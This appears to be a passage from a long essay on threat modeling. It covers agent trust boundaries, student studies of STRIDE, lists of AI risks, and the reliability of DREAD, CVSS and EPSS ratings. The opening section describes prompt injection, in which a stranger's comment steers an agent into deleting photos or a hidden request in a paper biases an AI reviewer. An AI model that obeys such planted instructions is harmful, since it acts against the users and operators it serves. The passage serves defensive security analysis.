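*Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists the places where an agent needs trust boundaries, including where it takes in outside content, retrieves documents, recalls memories, calls tools and deals with other agents. By Shostack's definition, a boundary exists only where a control can enforce it. Ordinary code can block a tool call, and the wrapper can withhold a comment from the model, but no control limits the comment's effect inside the model once it gets there. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) has analysts mark "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on their diagrams, and *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a category for attacks specific to agents. Both labels can remind a team to look for the problem, but they don't provide the missing control.

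Rescorla recommends treating the model as "maximally malicious" and asking what its tools would let it do. David C passes on a simple rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. The photo company could protect the album by having the deletion tool refuse every request made while a stranger's comment is in the model's input. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the employer caps the refunds. OpenAI also looks for paths from a "source", where an attacker can influence the system, to a "sink", an action that is dangerous in the wrong context. A data-flow diagram suits this search because the analyst can follow the arrows from the comment through the model to the deletion tool and put a check on the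 last arrow.

These limits make the agent less useful, because a member can't ask it to read the comments and then tidy up the album. They also protect only against harmful actions. Rescorla points out that someone can hide a request for a favourable review in a scientific paper that an AI will review, and this attack needs no tool.

Threat modeling methods designed for AI can still miss known risks. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on a small company's product that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The system's diagram had 10 processes, three of which used language models, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers compared the results with a standard list of ten risks for language model applications, nine of which were relevant. Two of the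 three methods found prompt injection. All three missed five of the nine risks, including supply-chain weaknesses and "excessive agency", which means giving a model too much power to act. The study covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge for themselves which threats matched which risks.

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel (2025), starts from assets. It identifies eight kinds of AI asset, including inputs, outputs, datasets and the model's learned numbers. For each one, the analyst records how much an attacker could do to it, on a finer scale than "safe" or "compromised". For example, an attacker who can rewrite a tool's description can add to the model's input, and so influence its output, without being able to read or replace the rest of the input. The photo company could do this analysis for a rented model it can't inspect by writing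 down what it assumes about the supplier. The method describes harm to the AI system and its users' data in more detail than STRIDE does, but the eight assets don't include people whom someone might harm with the model's answers.

### When the system includes the outside world

When a chatbot correctly explains to a novice why an experiment with a virus failed, a data-flow diagram shows only a question going in and a reply coming out. Every control has worked, just as every control worked when a member of the photo site posted pictures for burglars. To assess this danger, the analyst has to include the novice's skills, the laboratory and the suppliers of materials in the system.

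Rescorla reduces the problem to how far knowledge is the limiting factor in making such a weapon and how much of that knowledge a model can provide. The answers differ by weapon. In one experiment, two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature, but obtaining the nuclear material would have been much harder. For chemical and biological weapons, many starting materials are easier to get and the laboratory technique can be the difficult part, so a model's advice may matter more.

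A chain of steps leading to the harm could replace the diagram and show an analyst which of the model's abilities to test. In an invented example, a novice has a 0.8 chance of finding the necessary information, a 0.5 chance of obtaining the materials and a 0.02 chance of succeeding in the laboratory. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.008. A model that makes finding the information certain raises this to only 0.01, while a model that increases the chance of laboratory success to 0.2 raises it to 0.08.

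The chain lacks much of what made the diagram useful. The photo team knew when it had finished, but nobody can list every route to a weapon, and a capable model may open a new one, for instance by helping a novice use an automated laboratory that does the difficult work. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object to step-by-step attack maps even for ordinary AI products, because the analyst must start again with each new attack and needs to observe every place where a step occurs. A developer can't do that when the step occurs in a stranger's laboratory. Engineers can check a diagram against the code, but the numbers in a chain depend on expert opinion, past cases and experiments with harmless substitutes.

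The developer also controls only a small part of the chain. The photo company can put a check on any arrow in its own system, but an AI company can't decide who buys chemicals. Rescorla expects most defences against these weapons to be physical measures, such as restricting materials and detecting suspicious synthesis orders, because people can run openly available models without the developer's safeguards.

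## Do lists of threat categories find the threats that matter?

The photo team can examine all 38 pairs on its diagram and still overlook an attack, because the STRIDE table only suggests where to look and for what kind of harm. In experiments with students who used STRIDE, the average team missed between about 40 and 70 percent of the threats on the experimenters' own lists. Developers of advanced AI similarly work from lists of risk domains, and they have less evidence about what those lists leave out.

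### Counting what students missed

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students in computer science over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system through which newspapers publish digital editions and sell advertising. They had about 50 pages of documentation, Microsoft's catalogue of 12 threat trees, and lectures on STRIDE. Each team drew a data-flow diagram of all or part of the system, looked for threats, and wrote them up as misuse cases over about ten days. Two of the researchers marked the reports independently and disagreed on fewer than 4 percent of the 260 threats.

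They gave each team two scores. Precision is the share of the reported threats that are correct, and recall is the share of the existing threats that the team reported:

precision = correct / (correct + incorrect)

recall = correct / (correct + overlooked)

One team reported 22 correct threats and 6 incorrect ones, and overlooked 38. Its precision (22/28 = 0.79) and recall (22/60 = 0.37) were close to the ten-team averages of 0.81 and 0.36. But one team found 53 of 55 threats, while seven found fewer than 30 percent. On average, a team found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up, and teams that spent longer did not find more.

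In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system to which they had added logins and permission checks. Precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31. Across all three years, students overlooked 64 to 69 percent of the threats, and they seemed unaware of it. In the first two years they rated every step of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and conversations at their final exams also gave the researchers the impression that they were overconfident. The evidence of overconfidence is thin, because nobody asked the students to estimate how much they had missed.

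The 60 threats in the example came from the method's own checklists. Scandariato and colleagues went through Microsoft's threat trees, decided which entries applied to the publishing system, and counted an entry as overlooked if the team had given no example of it. A reported threat was correct only if it matched an entry, so a student who thought of a new attack would have received no credit for it. Attacks missing from the trees could not lower anyone's recall either. The 0.36 is therefore the share of the applicable checklist that the students covered. Their recall of all possible threats may have been lower, although some of the entries they skipped may have been trivial.

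### Two variants of the method

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) tested whether students miss fewer threats with STRIDE per interaction than with STRIDE per element. In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst considers two connected elements together, such as a sensor sending readings to a gateway. The researchers assigned 110 students in 27 teams to one variant or the other and gave them four hours to analyse a home monitoring system. One of the researchers listed the threats actually present in each team's diagram.

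The teams working per element had higher recall, the only one of the three overall measures on which the variants differed significantly. In both groups, some teams made up threats so that every combination in the table would have an entry, a mistake the table seems to make likely. Because of this and the misuse of a shortcut for treating similar elements together, about 30 percent of all reported threats were duplicates.

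*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students, most of them working in pairs, in about half the time. Precision was lower, and the study did not measure recall. At least one team in each group submitted a long list of categories without describing the threats, despite repeated warnings during training. One team reported 70 threats, of which 7 were correct.

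| Study and variant | Students | Precision | Recall | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years, per element | 41 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year, per element | 16 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per element | 110 in both groups | 0.60 | 0.62 | 4.35 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per interaction | | 0.60 | 0.49 | 3.27 |
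| Mbaka and Tuma, per element | 45 in both groups | 0.40 | not measured | 2.5 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per interaction | | 0.43 | not measured | 3.57 |

The rows are hard to compare because the systems, time allowed, team sizes and marking all varied. The choice of variant doesn't seem to matter much. The per-element variant was slightly more productive in 2018 and the per-interaction variant in 2022, but neither difference was statistically significant.

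Students also concentrated on certain categories. According to *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022), novices tend to report many tampering, information disclosure and denial-of-service threats, while experts spread their attention more evenly. The table itself contributes to this imbalance. On the photo site, those three categories account for 30 of the 38 pairs because they are the categories that apply to data flows, and most of the elements are data flows.

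### Finding the important threats

Recall counts every threat equally, but a company would rather find one serious threat than ten trivial ones. *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, therefore also examines threat priority, using case studies at two automotive companies. Fifteen people took part, including two students who only observed. At each company, one team used ordinary STRIDE and ranked its threats at the end. The other used a variant called eSTRIDE, in which the team first decides which assets matter most and which of their properties need protection. The team then follows only those assets through the diagram and skips the categories that don't threaten them.

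The first company's system lets a driver update a truck's software from a phone. If the main worry is that someone could install altered software, the eSTRIDE team can skip information disclosure, since reading the software does less harm than installing an altered version. The second company's system tests components for self-driving cars.

| | Truck updates: STRIDE | Truck updates: eSTRIDE | Driving tests: STRIDE | Driving tests: eSTRIDE |
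|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Correct threats both teams found | 6 | | 14 | |

The eSTRIDE teams found correct threats at about the same hourly rate as the other teams, but at least twice as many of theirs were high-priority. They did not find the high-priority threats sooner, because they spent the early hours analyzing assets. Each company had only one team per method, so the difference could also come from the people. The researchers also set the priorities themselves, with help from the companies in unclear cases. Still, the same pattern appeared among security experts at the truck maker and novices at the other company, which suggests that deciding what matters before going through the categories is worth the time.

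That decision has its own risk, since a team that ranks the wrong assets first won't look at the right ones. At the second company, the STRIDE team found two high-priority threats that the eSTRIDE team had missed.

### Assumptions that remove threats

Analysts also shorten their lists by making assumptions. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, collected 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of an online service that delivers invoices and payslips. Students wrote 91 of the models and experienced practitioners wrote five. About 59 percent of the assumptions excluded threats. For example, assuming that encryption keys are stored safely excludes every threat that begins with a stolen key. Most of the other assumptions explained why a threat applied or how urgent it was.

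Excluding threats in this way is reasonable if the assumption is true and someone can find it later. But only about 30 percent of the assumptions stated their effect on the threat model, so if the company later learns that its keys are not safe, nobody can easily tell which threats to reconsider. Van Landuyt and Joosen judged 6.5 percent of the students' assumptions implausible, and about a quarter of the students made at least one. One student assumed that delivery reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, although the reports reveal who has received and read a document. The students had only two and a half hours and may have excluded threats to save time, but the five practitioners used an even larger share of their assumptions, 74 percent, to exclude threats.

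A reviewer who sees an empty space in a threat model can't tell whether the team looked and found nothing, ruled the threat out by assumption, or never thought of it. For example, if the photo company assumes that its hosting firm's staff are honest, its threat model leaves out every attack those staff could make.

### Language models as threat modelers

Language models don't get tired by the thirtieth pair, so several groups have tried using them for this work. Early results were mixed. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sorting threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories. The best accuracy was 72 percent. Teams mainly need help finding threats, which is harder to score than sorting them.

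In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) measured how well two tools found known flaws, rather than comparing the tools' output with an expert's list. They gave each tool diagrams and descriptions of two applications that programmers had deliberately filled with flaws, 70 in all. The tools were Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which works from STRIDE, and the researchers' own ThreMoLIA, which combines GPT-5 with several published lists of threats, including three specific to AI. An expert then checked which of the flaws were covered by the threats each tool listed.

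ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 and Microsoft's tool covered 39. For the larger application, which had 63 flaws, ThreMoLIA's score came from merging two sets of results produced with extra documentation. With only the basic description, ThreMoLIA covered 46 and Microsoft's tool covered 35. Adamov and colleagues didn't count false positives, so a tool that produced a very long list would have had an advantage. They renamed the applications in case GPT-5 had seen them in training, but that may not have been enough to disguise them.

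Microsoft's tool found none of ten flaws in a bank's AI customer service, while ThreMoLIA found all ten. A security engineer could classify a hidden instruction to a chatbot as tampering or elevation of privilege, so the six categories cover that threat, but they didn't lead the tool to find it.

Other tests use less independent standards. *Auspex* (2025) describes an earlier system for banks that was trained and evaluated on threats produced by Microsoft's tool. Such a test can show that a model has learned to imitate the tool, but not that it finds anything the tool misses. In *ThreatForest* (2026), a panel of language models graded threats that another language model had written. A judge from a different model family came within one grade of the panel on 97.6 percent of the ratings. This suggests that the grades are consistent, but the paper warns that the grader and the generator can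 share blind spots, and it does not measure how often the system invents threats.

On the Shostack + Friends blog, Shostack takes these worries about accuracy and completeness seriously but asks what the alternative is. A model's threat list may improve a product if the company would otherwise have done no threat modeling or left it to untrained people.

### What categories are good for

The same defence applies to STRIDE. The students in the first study had no practical experience with the method, yet four in five of the threats they reported were correct. In the third year, they also wrote security requirements before and after using it. Beforehand, all four teams neglected authentication, although their instructions included it. Afterwards, they required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and a way for customers to check that they were dealing with the real publisher.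 This was their second attempt at the task, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Microsoft's table is also based on vulnerabilities in real products, so it directs beginners towards kinds of flaw that have occurred before.

Shostack prefers the table to brainstorming partly because it is repeatable, but the results at the truck maker weaken that argument. Two expert teams there analyzed the same system using the same six categories, and only 6 of the 19 threats they found between them were found by both. Other differences in their methods explain some of the gap. But two teams can work through the same questions from a table and still think of different attacks.

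The main argument against categories is that a full list can make an incomplete analysis look complete. A manager who sees an entry for every pair may conclude that the team has covered every threat, when the entries show only that it considered every pair. This was the problem with the teams that made up threats to fill the table or listed categories with no threats at all. It is a reason to ask for other evidence before treating the analysis as complete, but not to give up the list, since no experiment has shown that novices do better without one.

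### Lists of AI risks

Frontier safety frameworks also start from a list, and that list largely determines which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025 the company reduced the list to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological threats and some forms of autonomy to a second list for further research, and decided to handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for models and users.

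Others went in the opposite direction. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, specifies four systemic risks: loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The Code's first draft, from November 2024, also had separate entries for large-scale discrimination and for the automation of AI research. The final version requires developers to look for other systemic risks too, for example to public health or fundamental rights.

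Within about six months, one developer dropped persuasion, the EU's Code included a version of it, and another developer added it. The lists differ because they use different criteria, not because of new measurements of what models could do. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These conditions make sense for a policy that ties safeguards to test results, but by design they exclude dangers that nobody can measure yet and harms that build up slowly enough to be corrected.

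Tests of AI agents have a similar gap. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) examined ten security benchmarks and found that none covers attacks that continue from one session to the next, lie dormant, or change an agent's behaviour gradually. Developers therefore cannot use these benchmarks to show that a defence against such attacks works. Attacks on agents are a narrower subject than catastrophic risk, but any list of threats can omit a danger because it is hard to test.

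Broader taxonomies leave out less. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues published in August 2024, sorted 777 risks from 43 earlier lists into seven domains and 23 subdomains. A later update added a subdomain for risks from several AI systems interacting. The average source list mentioned 34 percent of the original subdomains, and the most comprehensive mentioned 70 percent. OpenAI's three tracked areas fit within two of the seven domains, malicious use and AI system safety, which isn't a fault in itself because a framework for catastrophes needn't cover unfair hiring software. But like the threat trees in the student experiment, the repository is limited to what people had already written down. It can show what one list lacks compared with the others, but it can't reveal risks missing from all of them.

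### Evidence that a list is incomplete

The overlap between independent teams gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate animal populations from animals they catch twice. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team found 13 threats, and the STRIDE team had found 6 of them. If the STRIDE team finds 6 out of every 13 threats that exist, its own 12 threats imply a total of

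12 × 13 / 6 = 26

The two teams found 19 different threats between them, so about 7 would remain unfound. The same calculation for the driving-test system gives 40 × 32 / 14, or about 91 threats, of which the teams found 58. The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every threat was equally easy to find. Obvious threats that everyone finds make the estimate too low, and teams searching different parts of the system, as these partly did, make it too high. AI developers could try this by asking two groups to write scenarios for the same model without seeing each other's work. Little overlap would be a clear warning that the groups had missed many scenarios, but a large overlap would be weaker evidence that they had found most of them, because both may have read the same frameworks.

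A second check is to compare the list with known flaws, as in Adamov and colleagues' experiment. Nobody has a catalogue of catastrophes caused with AI, but assessors can use smaller incidents and unexpected test results from the past year instead. For each one, they can ask whether anyone working from the previous year's list had written down that danger and tested for it. Asking only whether the incident fits a category is too lenient, because "loss of control" could include almost any failure of an AI system, just as "tampering" covers a hidden instruction that Microsoft's tool never suggested.

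A third method is to search for cases that the existing tests don't cover. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) does this for AI agents that use tools. A language model turns each case in a safety benchmark into a rule about what the agent must or must not do. The researchers give the agent a compact set of these rules and try it on newly generated cases. Any case in which the agent still acts unsafely is one the benchmark didn't cover. The share of uncovered cases rose as the researchers generated more. They report a curve rather than a measure of completeness, because the number of possible unsafe interactions has no limit. For a list of AI risks, a similar curve would show the total number of kinds of danger found after each month of searching. A curve that is still rising means the list is incomplete, but a flat one could mean either that the searchers have found nearly everything or that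 they have run out of ideas.

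## How reliable are the risk ratings in threat models?

Most teams decide which threats to deal with first by rating each one, but these ratings are less reliable than they look. Two people who agree on every fact about a threat can rate it very differently, and in one study most professionals changed at least one of their own severity ratings within nine months. Microsoft and the US government have both moved from calculated scores towards fixed tables and short lists of questions. These are closer to the thresholds that AI developers use.

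### One threat, two ratings

Meier, Mackman and colleagues (2003), in *Improving Web Application Security*, a Microsoft guide, gave a simple formula:

risk = probability × damage potential

One way to rate a threat is to score its probability and its damage potential from 1 to 10. Meier and colleagues warned that team members usually disagree about these scores. As a remedy, they offered DREAD, which rates five factors: damage potential, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works), exploitability (how easy it is to carry out), affected users and discoverability (how easily someone could find the flaw). In their version, each factor gets 1 to 3 points. A total of 12 to 15 is High, 8 to 11 is Medium and 5 to 7 is Low.

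Suppose two engineers at the photo company rate the threat that a member views private photographs by guessing their numbers.

| Factor | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Damage potential | 2: private photographs are sensitive | 2: private photographs are sensitive |
| Reproducibility | 3: it works every time | 3: it works every time |
| Exploitability | 3: a novice can change a number | 2: finding anything interesting takes a script |
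| Affected users | 3: every member's pictures are exposed | 1: each request exposes one picture |
| Discoverability | 3: the number is in the address bar | 1: few members would think of changing it |
| Total | 14, High | 9, Medium |

Both engineers have their facts right, but the first is rating everything the flaw makes possible, while the second is rating a typical use of it.

A wider scale leaves more room for disagreement. *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010* (Sullivan, 2010) describes a version of DREAD in which raters score each factor from 1 to 10 and average the scores. In its invented example, a developer and a tester find the same database flaw in an administrator's page. The developer's scores of 5, 10, 2, 1 and 1 average 3.8, while the tester gives five 10s. Both give the same reason for their damage potential scores, that an attacker could read and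 alter data, but the developer scores it 5 and the tester 10. The team fixes the flaw before release if the tester reports it first, but may well ship it if the developer does. Shostack objected that DREAD adds "numbers without defining their scales", which makes a judgment look like the output of an algorithm.

Definitions of the rating levels help only if they don't overlap. *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), another chapter of the University of Wisconsin course, assigns 5 points of damage to information disclosure and 8 to the compromise of non-sensitive user data. A leaked holiday picture fits both definitions, so it could score either 5 or 8. According to the chapter, various companies and government organisations still use DREAD.

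Discoverability caused the most trouble, though there is a case for including it, since attackers can't use a flaw none of them has found. *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, points out that a flaw can score 1 for discoverability on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, after someone publishes it. Suppose a team fixes everything above 6.5, and a flaw scores 7 on each of the other four factors. Its average is 5.8 on Monday and 7.6 on Tuesday, although the code hasn't changed. Developers also tend to underestimate how easily outsiders will find flaws in their product. At Microsoft, DREAD scores repeatedly conflicted with the ratings the company gave to flaws reported from outside, and according to the post, this led it to adopt the bug bar.

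### Looking up a severity

A bug bar is a table, fixed in advance, that lists a severity for each kind of flaw. The person who reports a flaw looks up its severity by choosing one of the six STRIDE categories, saying whether the flaw affects a server or a user's own computer, and picking the description that fits. In Sullivan's published sample, a flaw that lets someone take control of a server is Critical if the attacker needs no account and Important if the attacker has to log in first. Sullivan's set-up for Microsoft's bug-tracking software let a team raise the severity from the table but not lower it.

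The photo site's flaw falls under the table's rows for information disclosure on a server. It is Important if the attacker can find and read information anywhere on the system, Moderate if the attacker can easily read it from known locations, and Low if the attacker gets only random data. The two engineers might still disagree about which of the first two descriptions fits, but they could test what the flaw allows, and their ratings would be only one level apart. Sullivan's argument that the table gives consistent ratings is based on this design, not on a comparison of different people's ratings.

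Sullivan also wanted teams to ignore the release date and the amount of retesting when they decide whether to fix a security flaw. *The DREAD Pirates* argues instead that a team needs to know the cost of a repair as well as the severity. A flaw in a feature that customers depend on, such as macros in Microsoft Office, may get the highest score and still go unfixed. The two positions are easier to reconcile if teams record severity separately from the decision to fix. A manager may decide that a repair costs too much, but the severity rating should stay the same so that others can see how severe a flaw the manager accepted.

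### How CVSS calculates a score

A company that runs software from hundreds of suppliers can't use a separate bug bar for each. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains. Its base score runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the rater chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and each value except Scope has a numerical weight. For the photo site's flaw the choices might be:

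| Metric | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network: the attack works over the internet | 0.85 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low: it needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | Low: the attacker needs an ordinary account | 0.62 |
| User Interaction (UI) | None: the victim does nothing | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged: the harm stays within the flawed component | selects the formula |
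| Confidentiality (C) | High: private pictures leak | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | None: nobody can alter the pictures | 0 |
| Availability (A) | None: the site stays online | 0 |

Raters write these choices as a vector, AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N, and the calculation is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835

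base score = 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, rounded up to 6.5

Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium. But if a rater decides that the picture store is a separate component with its own security rules, Scope becomes Changed. This changes the formula and one of the weights, which raises the score to 7.7, or High.

The CVSS formula treats categories as if they were measurements. "High" and "Low" only rank confidentiality losses, but the formula weights them at 0.56 and 0.22, which makes a High loss count about two and a half times as much as a Low one. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University led by Jonathan Spring wrote in 2018 that the formula was not "empirically or theoretically justified". NIST (2022), the US standards institute, tested the formula against the expert opinion of CVSS's maintainers. Such a test can show that the formula summarises their judgments well, but not that those judgments predict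 harm.

People also read the score as a measure of risk, but the base score is the same wherever the software runs. *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) criticised CVSS for ignoring context and danger to human life, for example when a flaw is in a medical device. FIRST's own user guide has a section called "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk". In a 2019 mailing-list exchange, Bruce, a member of Intel's security response team, therefore blamed the misuse on poor vulnerability management, not CVSS. That is fair to its designers, but the misuse is common. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that 56 percent used it in risk assessment and 59 percent to set priorities, while only 55 percent used the optional scores that adjust for local conditions.

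### Whether raters agree

Two earlier studies, which Wunder and colleagues review, compared people's CVSS ratings with those in the US National Vulnerability Database. In Holm and Afridi's study, 38 percent of the ratings from 384 participants fell in a different severity band from the database's. Allodi and colleagues had 73 participants rate 30 vulnerabilities. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but even the more accurate groups gave a wide range of scores. The study left out the Scope metric because CVSS's own designers had trouble deciding its value.

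Wunder and colleagues asked 196 participants, who had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, to each rate four vulnerabilities from a set of eight. On all five vulnerabilities where the researchers examined Scope, about 60 percent of participants chose Unchanged and 40 percent chose Changed. One participant wrote that asking ten people gives you "10 coin tosses". On the photo site, whether the rating is Medium or High depends on the choice of Scope.

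Participants also disagreed about a flaw that lets an attacker plant malicious code on a web page, where it runs in every visitor's browser. In CVSS's official examples, visiting the page counts as "user interaction", but only 58 percent of participants agreed. Their agreement with one another scored 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none.

Neither years of experience with CVSS nor attendance at FIRST's courses made a significant difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30 percent of participants had never read them. At least one participant chose a false attack vector to get the low score that seemed right.

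Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again, mixed with two that were new to them. Sixty-eight percent put at least one of the repeated vulnerabilities in a different severity band, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43 percent) changed band. These figures probably overstate the inconsistency of everyday scoring, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose vulnerabilities and metrics that experts had found difficult. But the vulnerabilities were of common types, and the participants had no new information the second time.

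Most participants knew that scores were inconsistent and still found CVSS useful. One liked it "for the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring. In threat modeling generally, asking whether an attacker needs an account makes a rater look at the system, even if nobody converts the answer into a number.

### Severity and what attackers do

Version 4.0 of CVSS, published in 2023, changed both of the disputed metrics. It replaced Scope with separate ratings for the flawed system and other systems the flaw can affect, and it distinguishes a victim who only visits a page from one who has to be persuaded to do something. It also replaced the weights with a table of scores based on experts' comparisons of groups of similar flaws. Wunder and colleagues tested version 3.1, so their results don't show whether raters now agree more. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer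 Implementation Guide* describes the base score as worst-case severity and strongly recommends adding information about current threats and the user's own environment.

Few organisations can fix everything that scores highly. Sophos, a security company, cites research in which the median organisation could fix 15 percent of its open vulnerabilities in a month. The number of new vulnerabilities has about doubled since 2025, mainly because people now search for them with AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next day, against 48,150 in all of 2025. According to VulnCheck, the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, or about 1,400 of the 2026 total.

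Suppose half of the 100,000 flaws are rated High or Critical, and every exploited flaw is among them. Fixing everything with those ratings would then stop every exploited flaw. But a company running all the affected software would have to fix about 36 High or Critical flaws for each one under attack, and it couldn't use severity alone to choose among them.

The 1.4 percent figure should be read with caution. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because publication has grown partly through more organisations gaining the right to issue official identifiers for flaws. The share could therefore fall without any drop in attacks. Severity also has some relevance to attackers. Of the seven flaws labelled on Zero Day Clock's chart of attack attempts in early September 2026, six had severity scores above 9, although *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* claims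 that scores have no correlation with exploitation. The seventh scored 6.1, so a company that fixed only High and Critical flaws would have left it open. Seven flaws are too few to estimate a correlation, but they are consistent with attackers preferring severe flaws while ignoring most of them.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, EPSS draws on more than 1,400 features and can achieve the same coverage of risk as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work. Unlike a DREAD score, an EPSS prediction can be checked after 30 days against whether attackers have used the flaw. But EPSS doesn't account for what the affected machine does or how much damage its failure would cause.

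Spring and colleagues developed a different alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the score with a decision tree. The US government adopted this approach in June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an order from the US cybersecurity agency to federal civilian agencies, sets the urgency of a repair by four questions:

1. Can the public reach the vulnerable system?
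2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to exploit?
3. Can an attacker automate every step?
4. Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

Agencies must fix the most dangerous combinations within three days and may leave the least dangerous until a system's next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. They no longer have to set priorities by CVSS, and from about 7 December 2026 they must meet the new deadlines in every case. Like the bug bar, the order bases each action on a few factual answers rather than a total score.

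A decision tree can give the wrong rating if its inputs are wrong. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five flaws in a medical records system within 24 hours of the flaws receiving official numbers on 8 November. By 4 December none of the system's flaws was on CISA's list, so an agency relying on the list would have answered the second question incorrectly.

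### Impact times likelihood in AI systems

The 2003 formula, which multiplies likelihood by impact, is still common in risk management, but in February 2026 Microsoft argued against using it for AI systems at large scale. A failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. Microsoft wrote that multiplying a high impact by such a low likelihood "often creates false comfort" and pressures teams to dismiss severe risks.

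A risk rating can look reassuring because it uses the likelihood of harm in a single exchange when the decision concerns the whole product. Suppose a chatbot has 2 billion exchanges a day, and one in a million causes $10,000 of harm. Multiplying impact by likelihood gives an expected harm of one cent per exchange, which sounds negligible, but the same formula gives $20 million a day across all exchanges. A team can therefore correct the mistake without giving up the formula.

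Microsoft's argument is stronger against ratings. Meier and colleagues noted that if likelihood and damage are each scored from 1 to 10 and then multiplied, a near-certain nuisance (10 × 1) gets the same score as a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 10). The damage scale counts a catastrophe as only ten times as bad as minimal damage, when it might be a million times as bad.

The argument is also strong where nobody knows the likelihood. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the likelihood is usually an expert's guess, and a risk rating calculated by multiplying by that guess is no more reliable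 than the guess.

Microsoft recommends prioritizing threats by impact and using likelihood to decide how to respond. Rare, severe failures might go to human reviewers, while frequent ones need automatic controls. This stops a team from ignoring a severe threat because someone called it unlikely. But a team with five severe threats and time for only two still has to choose where to start, and even a rough estimate of likelihood is better than none.

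### Thresholds and severity scales for AI

Capability thresholds resemble a bug bar more than a DREAD score, because assessors compare a model with a written description instead of adding or multiplying ratings. This avoids the false precision of a score of 6.5, but the descriptions are much harder to apply than those in a bug bar. A tester can find out in minutes whether an attacker needs an account. Whether a model can "significantly help" a person with a science degree to make a weapon depends on how much help counts as significant and on a chain of events outside the laboratory.

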